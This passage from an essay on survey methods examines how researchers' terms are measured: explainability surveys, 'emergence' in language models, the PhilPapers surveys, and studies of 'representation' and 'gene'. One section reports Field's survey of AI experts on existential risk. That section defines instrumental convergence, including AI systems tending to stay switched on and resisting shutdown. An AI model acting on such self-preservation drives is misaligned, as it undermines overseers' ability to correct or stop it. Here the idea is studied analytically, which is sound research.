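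Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, but about what they had done in a recent project, not about definitions. Their main results cover 34 respondents and exclude nine who had used only easy-to-follow models. They asked respondents how they had evaluated the "correctness" of their explanations. For the 34, an explanation might not match what the model was really doing. Fifteen compared their explanations with expert knowledge, 12 used quantitative metrics, and eight either didn't check for a match or assumed one. For the other nine, the explanation was the model, so there was nothing to match. Some of them pointed this out, and others apparently thought the question was whether experts found the explanation useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues noticed this problem because they had also asked which methods people used.

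Of the 34 respondents, 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation and 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven said both. Those seven may have been right, since a partly wrong explanation can still lead someone to a bug, but the overlap suggests that "a good explanation" has no settled meaning in practice. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides little evidence about that field.

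Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model read 617 conference papers on explainability and interpretability. It found a formal definition of either goal in only 11%. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, so its error rate may have been about as large as the 11% it reported. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, though formal definitions are probably uncommon.

Published definitions can also differ from what people say when asked. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found at least four meanings of "emergent properties" in papers on language models. An emergent property may be one that:

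- a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it to;
- a model learned from its training data;
- large models have and smaller ones lack;
- appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

Whether language models have emergent properties depends on which of these definitions is used. Models obviously have properties that they learned from data. Sudden jumps in ability may come from the scoring, since an all-or-nothing test can show a leap when the underlying skill improves smoothly. The definition based on explicit training is ambiguous. ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, and its developers may not have intended to teach it chess, but the internet is full of recorded games. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody can show that a property arose without relevant training data, because methods for tracing a model's outputs back to that data are too weak.

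The lecture slides *Part 2. Facts on LLMs* (Rogers, 2025) report a survey of 220 NLP researchers and PhD students. Most of them equated emergence with generalisation, which does not quite match any of the four meanings. By contrast, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a review of about 100 papers, most of which use the word for abilities that appear abruptly as models or their training data grow. Someone who relied on those papers would have misunderstood what most of the survey respondents meant.

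Most of Rogers's respondents also said that they did not believe in emergence. They were probably rejecting some stronger claim that they associate with the word, because many of their answers, taken literally, would mean that language models do not generalise at all. Breaking down the answers by what each respondent meant by "emergence" would help settle this.

### When respondents don't know the argument

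Respondents can also answer a question about an idea they have never encountered. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI, mostly authors from a major machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and a tenth were safety researchers.

Field asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The rest knew a little about it, so at least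 37% had heard of it.

About 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The 43% could include people who knew the main arguments and rejected them, and people who knew of the risks only from films about killer robots. Respondents who knew less about the safety literature tended to be less worried, so Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

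The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. And the safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, could have produced some of the correlation. Comparing academics who knew the terms with academics who didn't would be more informative.

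Researchers may also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Field asked respondents whether they agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", which is close to a plain-language statement of instrumental convergence. Although 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed with the statement, so at least one respondent in seven must have agreed while barely knowing the term. Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than academics did, with averages of 3.7 and 3.35 on a five-point scale. The word "spontaneously" may have put some safety researchers off, because the theory is that such drives would arise for a reason.

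Field's survey included an experiment that might have separated ignorance from disagreement. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. If they had been sceptical only because they had never seen the arguments, the warnings should have changed some minds. No text had a significant effect, and Field takes this as support for the view that experts hold robust worldviews. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, and each text took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

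A better test would explain the specific idea. For example, a survey could give a random half of its respondents a short account of instrumental convergence, then ask everyone whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off, whatever its final goal. If the two halves answered differently, unfamiliarity would explain part of the disagreement. Respondents who could correctly restate the argument but still rejected it would be disagreeing with the argument itself.

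Even for respondents who know the subject, a survey statement has to be clear. The safety researchers in Field's survey firmly rejected the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", with an average of 1.3 out of 5, but were much closer to the middle, at 2.6, on whether future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives". These averages are rough because there were only about ten safety researchers. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the second result, since they knew the safety literature better than anyone else in the sample. They may have been unsure what future systems will be like, or what it would mean for an AI to have goals of its own.

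## How did philosophers survey their own field?

Philosophers also disagree about basic concepts, and often about whether they are discussing the same thing. The most thorough attempt to count their opinions is a pair of surveys by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) reports the first survey, from November 2009, which put 30 questions to the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments and received answers from 931 (47%). *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the second, from October and November 2020, which had 100 questions and received answers from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world, 23% of its target population of 7,685.

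### Choosing 100 questions

The 2020 survey kept the 30 original questions so that the two sets of answers could be compared. The other 70 came from long consultation with PhilPapers' editors and with philosophers on blogs and social media, and a trial run with the editors. Each new question had to work as multiple choice, and the organisers wanted at least half of the target population to know the issue. PhilPapers (2020) published a planning document that lists dozens of rejected candidates, including whether human-level AI is possible.

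The familiarity rule was hard to keep. One question was whether the continuum hypothesis, a famous claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is definitely true or false. Of the 1,110 people who saw it, 57% skipped it or said they didn't know enough to answer.

Few people will answer 100 questions on request, so everyone got the same 40, plus 10 drawn at random from the other 60. Each of those 60 was therefore assigned to about 300 people. Respondents could then continue if they liked, and just over half answered all 100. The random draw matters because people who volunteer for extra questions may differ from the rest. Among everyone who saw the question about immortality, 43% said they would choose it and 40% said they would not. Among those assigned the question at random, 37% would and 44% would not. Some of that gap may be chance, since the random group had only about 300 people, but anyone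 who looked only at the larger sample would have reported that more philosophers would choose immortality than would not.

The questions were very short. One was, in full, "Free will: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" Bourget and Chalmers considered spelling out each view, but thought longer descriptions would require many more arbitrary choices and introduce new ambiguities. They also expected people to report the results using the short labels anyway, so using the same labels in the questions seemed least misleading. Michael and colleagues similarly left "understand" undefined in their survey of language researchers.

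Some of the disagreement in the survey may be verbal. One question asked whether gender is biological, psychological, social or unreal, and about 63% of respondents chose "social", alone or with another answer. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers note that many people use "sex" for the biological category and "gender" for the social one, which makes gender social by definition. Someone who uses the words this way could choose "social" and agree on every fact with someone who uses them interchangeably and chooses "biological". Bourget and Chalmers accept that the answers partly reflect definitions, say that this is common throughout the survey, and still consider the responses informative. The responses show which sentences philosophers will endorse, but it would take further questions to find out how much of the disagreement is verbal.

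### What the answer options prevent

In 2009, respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" any of the named views, choose one of nine other answers, or skip the question. Most of these options prevent a particular mistake in reading the results:

- "Accept" and "lean toward" keep convictions apart from hunches. About 85% of those who sided with atheism accepted it outright, compared with a third of those who thought that aesthetic value is objective.
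- "Accept both", "reject both", "accept an intermediate view" and "accept another alternative" mean that nobody has to join a camp for want of anything better to tick.
- People who object to the question itself can call it "too unclear to answer" or deny that it has a correct answer at all.
- "Insufficiently familiar with the issue" keeps out guesses, and "agnostic/undecided" is for people who know the arguments and still can't decide.

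Two of the 2009 questions show why the last few options are useful. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is almost always right has put a million dollars in a closed box if they expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if they expected the player to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Should the player take only the closed box or both? About 47% of philosophers chose neither answer. Half of those said they weren't familiar enough with the problem, and most of the others were undecided.

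Another question was whether knowledge rests on experience (empiricism) or on reason (rationalism), and 37% chose neither. Of all respondents, 11% held an intermediate view, 10% found the question too unclear and 6% accepted both, while hardly anyone said they knew too little to answer. On a five-point scale, many of those who took neither side would have ended up in the middle on both questions, which would have hidden that Newcomb's problem needed better-informed respondents and the question about knowledge needed better wording.

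The 2020 survey also let respondents accept, reject, or lean for or against each view separately, or write in an alternative. One philosopher, whose answers are public on PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, wrote that compatibilism and "no free will" are both true: people have no free will, but determinism doesn't rule it out. Compatibilists usually believe that people do have free will, so a forced choice would have grouped this respondent with people who believe the opposite.

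Respondents had to evaluate each option separately on two questions, one about philosophical methods and one about other minds. On the other-minds question, which was about which groups have some conscious members, 39% accepted or leaned toward including future AI systems, 27% rejected or leaned against including them, and about a third did neither. For the AI systems of 2020, 3% accepted or leaned toward including them and 82% rejected or leaned against it.

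Separate evaluation means that every view can have two percentages. The question on normative ethics offered three theories. Deontology holds that people have duties that don't depend only on results, consequentialism that only results matter, and virtue ethics that good character is central. Of the 1,785 respondents, 44 skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the remaining 1,741:

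| Theory | Inclusive: endorsed it, alone or with others | Exclusive: endorsed only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Deontology ranks second by the inclusive count, which covers everyone with some sympathy for a theory, and last by the exclusive count, which covers only those who endorsed that theory alone. The rankings differ because 39% of those who endorsed deontology also endorsed another theory, compared with 30% of those who endorsed consequentialism. Overall, about 16% endorsed more than one theory, and 18% gave some other answer.

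Even this probably understates how many philosophers combine theories. Thirty-one people wrote in "pluralism" as an alternative view instead of marking several theories, so they weren't counted under any of the three. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that some people missed the option to combine answers and that perhaps they should have made it more prominent.

### Patterns behind the percentages

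Bourget and Chalmers scored each answer from −2 for rejecting a view to +2 for accepting it, then calculated correlations between views. The strongest in 2020, at 0.72, was between believing in God and thinking that design explains why the laws of physics seem finely tuned to allow life. This is unsurprising, since few people would accept a cosmic designer and deny that there is a God. Theism also had a correlation of 0.45 with libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. This correlation is more informative because neither belief implies the other.

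Correlations can also suggest whether respondents understood the questions consistently. One question asked whether a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter, and another asked whether they would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. The answers correlated at 0.65, which is what we would expect if most respondents applied the same idea of survival to both.

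Smaller correlations can still reflect noticeable differences. In the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found a correlation of 0.2 between naturalism and non-cognitivism, with 70% of non-cognitivists being naturalists, compared with 52% of their opponents. Naturalism is roughly the view that philosophy should be continuous with science, and non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgments don't state facts. With about 2,000 pairs of answers to compare, some correlations will appear by chance, and Bourget and Chalmers present theirs as exploratory.

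Specialists often differed from other philosophers. Among those who took a side on Newcomb's problem in 2020, 22.7% of decision theorists would take one box, compared with 46.1% of other philosophers. Perhaps decision theorists know better arguments for taking both boxes, such as that the money is already in them and the choice can't change it. But people also choose their specialism partly because of what they already believe. The largest gap was in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists who took a side believed in God, compared with 17% of others, and many of those specialists were presumably believers before they took up the subject. The survey can't separate these explanations, which matters when deciding whether to give specialists' answers extra weight.

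In the 2009 survey, specialists also rejected the choices on offer somewhat more often than non-specialists, 15.4% of the time compared with 12.2%. On empiricism and rationalism, 39% of specialists rejected the choices. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that such debates need finer or clearer distinctions. The same might happen in an interpretability survey with a question such as "Are features real?" If many of the people who study features rejected the choices, that would be a reason to rewrite the question.

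### What changed between the surveys

Comparing the headline figures from the 2009 and 2020 surveys can exaggerate how much philosophers' views changed. Support for virtue ethics was 18.2% in both years when the organisers compared similar departments and counted only people who endorsed a single theory. The 2020 figure was 37.0% when it included people who endorsed more than one theory, but that survey also covered a much broader population and made it easier to endorse several theories.

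For their main comparison, they used a measure called "swing". They took the percentage who endorsed a view, subtracted the average percentage for all the views offered on that question, and calculated how much this difference had changed since 2009. The largest swing was −7.5 points, away from invariantism, which denies that the standards for saying that someone "knows" something vary with context.

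The next largest swing was 6.7 points towards non-classical logic, which gives up at least one standard rule of reasoning, such as the rule that every statement is either true or false. Support for non-classical logic rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. Most of the swing came from a fall in support for classical logic, from 51.6% to 39.8%, while the share giving any other answer grew by 10 points. Some of those people may have changed their minds, and others may have endorsed both kinds of logic, which the 2020 survey made easier. The measure corrects for a change of format that lowers support for every view by the same number of points, but not for one that lowers it more for the most popular view.

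The organisers also compared the 2009 and 2020 answers of people who took both surveys. Most swings were under two points, which they took as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a swing is only the net change. If 50 people abandoned a view and 50 others adopted it, the swing would be zero.

### Do philosophical views come in packages?

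Bourget and Chalmers also used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that account for many answers. In 2009, they extracted seven components and could make sense of five. The first combined belief in God, libertarian free will and the view that the mind is not purely physical, which they labelled "anti-naturalism". The other four concerned the objectivity of values, the role of reason in knowledge, realism about the world, and whether things like the content of a thought depend on facts outside the thinker. The sixth component grouped deontology with the belief that a teletransporter kills its passengers and with a theory of time, a connection they found "mysterious".

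Bourget and Chalmers conclude that a philosopher's views on these five issues appear to determine many of their answers to the survey. That is a rather strong conclusion, given that the five components accounted for about 34% of the variation in the answers. The 2020 results suggest weaker links between views, since the best set of ten answers the organisers could find explained only 12% of the variation in the others. Both analyses also depend on the choice of questions. A survey with five questions about God would probably find a religious dimension whether or not religious views influenced many of the other answers.

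### Guessing the results

In 2009, the organisers also ran a second survey, the Metasurvey, which asked philosophers to predict the results of the first. Of the target population, 216 took part. For each question, they gave the percentage of the target group that they expected to choose each view and the percentage that would give any other answer. Because they greatly underestimated the other answers, Bourget and Chalmers left those out and rescaled both the predictions and the results to add up to 100%. These are some of the comparisons:

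| View | Average prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific theories describe a real world (scientific realism) | 67% | 87% |
| Some truths hold purely because of what words mean (the analytic–synthetic distinction) | 50% | 71% |
| There are moral facts (moral realism) | 53% | 67% |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 68% | 46% |
| The mind is physical | 72% | 68% |
| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | 60% | 60% |

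Philosophers' beliefs about their colleagues' views were off by about 15 percentage points on average, enough to mistake a 65–35 majority for an even split. Bourget and Chalmers call these beliefs "substantially inaccurate". Random guessing pulls averages towards 50%, which could explain some of the errors but not the one for aesthetic value. There, the average prediction was much further from 50% than the true figure, and philosophers were wrong about which side had the majority.

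Philosophers' average prediction for Newcomb's problem was almost perfect, but individual philosophers missed by about 16 points. Some guessed too high and others too low, so the errors cancelled out. The same could be true of the language researchers, whose average prediction of their field's split over "understanding" was almost exact. A survey that reports only average predictions can therefore make people look better informed than they are.

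Philosophers underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points on average and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4 points. These errors are small, but alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey erred in the same direction, underestimating how many colleagues agreed with them.

Bourget and Chalmers think such mistakes affect what philosophers write. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction but leaves it out of an article it would strengthen, because she believes most colleagues reject it. In fact, a large majority accept it, so her article is needlessly weaker. They argue that received wisdom depends less on what most people believe than on what most people think the majority believes. This is plausible, but the Metasurvey measured only the mistaken beliefs, not their effect on anyone's work.

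The organisers didn't repeat the Metasurvey in 2020. PhilPapers explained that a repeat would be less interesting now that the first results were well known. That was a missed opportunity, because a second Metasurvey could have shown whether publishing the results had corrected philosophers' beliefs about one another.

### Questions that don't fit

An essay in the magazine The Point objects to the survey's format. It argues that the survey encourages people to see philosophy as a set of clear questions with two or three possible answers, when much of the best work challenges the questions. One example is Cora Diamond's paper "Eating Meat and Eating People". Diamond is plainly troubled by eating animals, but her main point is that the usual arguments against it misunderstand what is at stake. Someone who agreed with her could tick "vegetarianism", and the results would not distinguish them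 from the people she was criticising.

The answer options partly address this objection, because respondents can call a question unclear or write in another view, and the high rejection rates among specialists show that many do. But respondents who reject a question still can't replace it with a better one, and the headline percentages don't show why they objected. The essay also doubts that adding different questions would help, because those would still come with a short list of answers.

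Bourget and Chalmers accept the related criticism that the 2020 questions favour traditional issues in analytic philosophy, the style dominant in English-speaking departments. Philosophers from other traditions told them the questions were alienating, and even some analytic philosophers found the questions old-fashioned. Reweighting the answers to match the target population's specialisms and genders changed few results by more than three points, but it could not make up for questions missing from the survey.

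The familiarity rule caused part of the problem. The organisers looked for questions from other traditions but struggled to find any that enough respondents would know, and older questions tended to be more familiar than newer ones. They now think they could perhaps have relaxed the rule. It would be even more restrictive in a field as young as interpretability, where some of the most important disputes may be only a year or two old. It would also have excluded instrumental convergence from Field's survey of AI experts, most of whom barely knew the term. An alignment survey could instead put less familiar questions only to respondents who say they know the issue, and report how many do.

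## How can a survey find out what researchers mean by a word?

The PhilPapers surveys counted how many philosophers endorse a label such as "compatibilism", but didn't record what each of them meant by it. Asking people for definitions may not reveal this, because people can use a word competently for years without being able to state the rule they follow. Linguists have another method, called elicitation, in which they describe situations, ask people whether a word applies to each, and infer the meaning from the pattern of answers. If someone calls a backless stool a chair but won't call a bench one, their use of "chair" seems to depend on how many people the object seats and not on whether it has a back, even if they have never thought about it.

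In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) applied this method to "representation", a word that brain researchers use about as freely as interpretability researchers use "feature". Favela doubted other philosophers' repeated claim that everyone knows what neuroscientists mean by the word. He and Machery wanted to know whether researchers have a reasonably clear idea of what must be true of brain activity for it to count as a representation, and what follows if it does. They weren't demanding a strict definition, since few concepts outside mathematics have one and science manages without.

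### Faces, houses and six descriptions

Favela and Machery's assistants collected email addresses from university websites and sent 14,338 emails. University servers blocked many of them, and the survey also went out on blogs, mailing lists and social media, so nobody can calculate a proper response rate. 736 people completed the survey, and Favela and Machery analysed the answers of 520: 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. They excluded people below graduate level, people who couldn't say at the end what the study had been about, and people who gave the same number throughout. They also excluded cognitive scientists, because too few had replied.

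Each vignette described an invented brain experiment. In one, people look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while an electrode records from single neurons in the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces. Respondents saw sample pictures and a graph of the activity, then rated six descriptions of it from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The two causal descriptions were that the activity "responds to" and "processes" what the person sees. Another was that the activity "carries information" about what the person sees. The other three were that it "represents", "identifies" and "is about" what the person sees, which philosophers call "intentional" descriptions because they treat the activity as standing for something, as a word or a map does.

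Everyone answered four such studies in random order. The first three each had two versions, and chance decided which one a respondent saw.

| Study | What the vignette described | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A single neuron, or a whole brain area | None found |
| Specificity | An area that responds only to faces, or to houses too | More agreement among psychologists when the area responded only to faces; no clear effect among neuroscientists |
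| Function | Activity that merely correlates with faces, or that also belongs to a wider network | None found |
| Error | A face area that responds, once, to a house (one version only) | Neuroscientists and psychologists unwilling to say that it "misrepresents" |

The overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations. But when they rated whether a particular piece of brain activity represented what the person saw, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". They rated the other two intentional descriptions about as low, but accepted the causal descriptions and "carries information". The answers on "represents" formed a single peak near the middle of the scale, so the average did not come from two opposing camps. The three disciplines differed very little.

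Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise for how researchers use it. For example, brain areas that control movement sometimes become active when people think about a concept, and researchers disagree about whether this activity is part of how the brain represents the concept or just a side effect. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can settle this without first saying what a representation is. They suggest either reforming the concept by specifying what it requires, or eliminating it. Their preprint *The Untenable Status Quo* (Favela and Machery, 2022) is more strongly worded, describing uses of the word as "unclear and confused", as is their *Reply to Ben Baker*, which says that neuroscientists and psychologists "do not really know what 'representation' means".

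### What the middle answer could mean

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the middle answers, where people neither agreed nor disagreed. The lack of an effect in the scale study is weak evidence by itself, because someone with a definite view about scale, that both neurons and whole areas can represent things, would also answer both versions alike. Favela and Machery recognise the same problem in the function study, where respondents might believe that a reliable correlation is enough for representation. They think uncertainty is more likely because so many people gave middle answers.

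But a seven-point scale has no separate option for "it depends" or "the description doesn't say". A neuroscientist might use "represents" in a strict and clear sense, in which activity represents faces only if the brain uses it to recognise them. If the vignette doesn't say whether the brain does so, this neuroscientist should answer "neither agree nor disagree", despite being certain what "represents" means.

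The function study is some evidence against this explanation, since it supplied part of the missing information and the answers on "represents" hardly changed. However, it told respondents only that the area belonged to a network, not that face recognition depended on it. Baker adds in *Commentary on Favela and Machery* that such brief descriptions blur two ideas of function: what a part causally contributes to a larger system, and what it evolved to do. He proposes comparing activity in a small process found in only one species with activity in a large, evolutionarily old one. A simpler version, offered here as an illustration, would tell some respondents that people could no longer recognise faces when experimenters switched the area off. If agreement with "represents" then rose sharply, the original vignettes gave too little information. If most answers stayed in the middle of the scale,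 Favela and Machery's diagnosis would look much stronger.

The error study has a similar weakness. Most philosophers think that anything that can represent can also misrepresent. A map can misrepresent a city, but smoke is only a sign of fire and can't misrepresent it. Favela and Machery infer that researchers who talk of representations but won't talk of misrepresentation are failing to distinguish representing something from being a sign of it. A reader of their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (2024) suggested that scientists may want to know more before saying the brain has made a mistake. Favela and Machery conceded that the data can't rule this out, but pointed out that the face area is well known and that responding to a house doesn't seem to be its function.

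The published statistics partly support the reader's suggestion. The choice among the six descriptions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in answers in the first three studies, but only about 2% in the error study. Respondents were almost as reluctant to describe an error in causal terms as in terms of representation. They may have been unwilling to say that the brain had gone wrong at all. If so, their answers about errors are little help in finding out what they mean by "represent".

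The respondents' caution is also odd, because published papers freely say that this area represents faces. The neuroscientist John Krakauer offers an explanation in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), a podcast discussion with Favela, Machery and some of their critics. He thinks the question itself makes people notice a distinction they ignore in their everyday work. The format may encourage this, since someone who has just agreed that the area "responds to" faces might assume that "represents" must mean something more. If so, the survey measured what researchers say on reflection, although elicitation is meant to capture how they normally use a word. Showing each respondent only one of the six descriptions would be an easy way to check.

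The philosopher Rosa Cao has objected that researchers might also use the word confidently in cases the survey didn't include. The neuroscientist Middlebrooks says his colleagues often use "representation" just for the shape of the activity they have recorded, without claiming that it stands for anything. Krakauer thinks the choice of word depends on which part of the nervous system a researcher studies. He says researchers call a correlation between neural activity and the outside world a representation when they find it in the prefrontal cortex, which is associated with thinking, but usually not when they find the same kind of correlation in the spinal cord. Machery called this plausible and suggested testing it by analysing published texts. Vignettes that describe the same result in both places could also test it.

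Favela and Machery wanted to compare specialisms within neuroscience, but their sample was too small. They point out that a sharp split between specialisms should have produced two peaks in the responses. That is a fair argument about the vignettes they used, but we can't infer from it how the same people would have described a spinal reflex.

Even the near-unanimous answer about cognition is ambiguous. Inman Harvey, a long-standing critic of the concept of representation, commented on the précis that two people might both say yes without realising how much they disagreed, one because representations help to explain thinking and the other because they are among the things a theory of thinking has to explain.

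### Asking what a concept is good for

In a commentary with the same title as the original paper, Richmond (2023) accepts that researchers are unsure which brain activity counts as a representation, but denies that this is a reason to reform or drop the concept. It would be a reason only if the concept were meant to sort brain activity into representations and everything else, or if its other uses depended on that sorting. Richmond points out that scientific concepts have other uses. For example, researchers have studied misinformation as a virus and traffic as a fluid because the mathematics of epidemics and flowing liquids proved useful. A survey asking traffic engineers to rate the statement "the traffic is a fluid" would find little agreement and would not show what the concept is used for.

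This is a good objection to eliminating the concept on the basis of the survey, but the comparison with traffic is imperfect. Nobody who models traffic as a fluid thinks it is one, but nearly all of Favela and Machery's respondents said that cognition really does involve representations. If they mean that literally, it is fair to ask which brain activity they mean. Richmond claims only that the survey didn't test whether the concept is useful.

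He recommends finding out by asking what researchers can do with a concept once they have applied it. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has studied the concept of function this way, comparing what people can predict or generalise from a description of what a system is for with what they can from a description of its mechanism. A survey on representation could do something similar. For example, half the respondents might read that a brain area "represents" faces and the other half that it "responds to" faces, with everything else the same. Everyone would then predict whether the area becomes active when someone imagines a face, and whether damage to it would make faces harder to recognise. If the first group's predictions differed from the second's and largely agreed with one another, "represents" would have a definite meaning for that group.

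Such a survey would also fill a gap in the original survey. Favela and Machery say that an imprecise concept leaves people unsure when it applies and what follows from applying it. Their first three studies tested only the first kind of uncertainty, and the fourth tested a single consequence, the possibility of error.

Favela and Machery have since become more sympathetic to vague concepts. Their précis adds a third option, which is to accept that imprecision can be useful because it lets people in different disciplines talk to one another. In the podcast, Machery says he has grown sceptical of reform because scientists tend to ignore or quickly distort the improved definitions philosophers offer. Favela would still rather get rid of the word. Both men are looking at the same data, so their disagreement must come from something else, such as their views about how useful the word is and how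 easily scientists could replace it.

### When do two stretches of DNA count as the same gene?

Favela and Machery give the gene as an example of a usefully vague concept. In *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004) had already surveyed biological scientists at the University of Sydney about it. They wanted to test a claim by philosophers and historians that biologists in different fields conceive of genes differently, and that this affects both their research and how outsiders interpret it. One proposed distinction is between "gene-P", which researchers identify by its effect on an organism's traits whatever its exact sequence, and "gene-D", which they identify by its sequence and which may contribute to many different traits.

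An annotated draft of the questionnaire, *Representing the Role of Genes in Development* (Stotz, 1999), first asks respondents to mark every short answer to "What is a gene?" that they agree with, and then to choose the best one. Later, it asks them to do the same with a list of longer definitions. Respondents can therefore accept several definitions and still show which one they prefer.

The draft then described 22 pairs of DNA sequences for respondents to judge as "the same gene" or not. One clear-cut pair had identical sequences at matching positions in different cells of the same organism. Most of the others tested a possible requirement. In one, the sequences differed by a single "silent" mutation, which leaves the resulting protein unchanged. In another, identical sequences had evolved independently in different groups of organisms. A biologist who accepted the clear-cut pair but rejected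 the independently evolved one probably treats common descent as part of what makes two sequences the same gene.

Notes beside many of the pairs seem to record the votes of 13 people who tried out the questions. Eleven accepted the clear-cut case and two rejected it. The vote was 8 to 5 in favour when the sequences differed by one silent mutation, but 10 to 3 against when several silent mutations significantly changed how active the gene was. When the sequences had evolved independently, five accepted the pair and six did not. Thirteen people are too few to establish what biologists in general think, but their votes illustrate how a survey can locate the boundary of a concept by changing a case in small steps. The trial also exposed a typing error that had made one of the 22 pairs meaningless.

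The draft included a question of the kind Richmond later recommended. It asked about the "methodological value" of the gene concept and offered answers such as predicting an organism's traits, having a starting point for studying complex molecular processes, or having a handy term whose meaning depends on context.

The Sydney results, which came from a single university, gave what Stotz and colleagues call "tentative support" to some of the proposed differences between fields. In *Genes*, Stotz and Griffiths explain that they wanted to map how the concept of a gene varies and to study the causes and effects of that variation, not to find the correct definition.

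The survey of biologists was also meant to test philosophers' accounts of the gene concept, and *What Concept Analysis in Philosophy of Science Should Be* (2004) objected to that aim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* explains, philosophers who propose a precise concept of the gene often want to replace sloppy thinking with something better, so finding that biologists don't think that way would not refute them. The encyclopedia adds that a survey could still show philosophers where to look. For example, if evolutionary and developmental biologists answered differently, that would be a reason to examine whether their work calls for different concepts.

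One of these precise concepts suggests how a badly specified survey question could make a respondent seem confused. Cells copy some stretches of DNA, called introns, into RNA and then cut them out before making a protein. On one analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a gene is always a gene *for* a particular product. The gene for the first RNA copy includes the introns, and the gene for the finished protein leaves them out. Biologists can therefore be consistent even though they sometimes count introns as part of the gene and sometimes don't. A biologist with this concept could only answer "it depends" if asked whether introns belong to a gene, but could give a definite answer if the question named the product.

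### Replacing one vague question with several

Two papers from 2026 do something similar for "representation". Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, divide the claim that a brain response represents some property of the world into four questions:

- **Sensitivity:** how much does the response reveal about the property?
- **Specificity:** how much of the variation in the response is due to the property?
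- **Invariance:** does the response stay the same when other things change, such as the lighting on a face?
- **Functionality:** does the rest of the brain use the response, for example to guide behaviour?

They define the first three mathematically. If *s* is the property and *r* is the response, sensitivity is *I(s;r)/H(s)*. *H(s)* is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the brain, and *I(s;r)* is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. Sensitivity runs from 0, when the response removes none of the uncertainty, to 1, when it removes all of it.

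Suppose that half the apples in an experiment are ripe, and that a neuron fires at one of four equally common rates. Two of the rates occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones. Anyone who knows the firing rate can tell whether the apple is ripe, so sensitivity is 1. But something else determines which of the two possible rates occurs, so ripeness explains only half of the uncertainty about the firing rate, and specificity is 0.5. Neuroscientists who agree on every fact about this neuron could still call it a perfect representation of ripeness if they care about sensitivity, or a mediocre one if they care about specificity.

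Pohl and colleagues use apples to show why invariance matters. If all ripe apples are red and all unripe ones are green, a neuron that responds only to colour will seem to represent ripeness. Testing it with a variety that can be green when ripe exposes the mistake, because the neuron responds the same way to ripe and unripe green apples.

These distinctions help show what the face vignettes lacked. Favela and Machery varied something close to specificity in their second study and part of functionality in their third, but none of their studies varied invariance. A respondent who thought all four properties mattered never had enough information to agree. A survey based on the framework could describe all four and ask which of them a response must have to "represent" a face. Pohl and colleagues don't say what combination is enough, so respondents would have to decide that for themselves.

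*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three levels at which researchers use the word. At the first level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a form the system could use. For example, the signals leaving the eye contain information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process them further before that information is easy to extract. At the third, the system must actually use the state, so that it affects what the system does.

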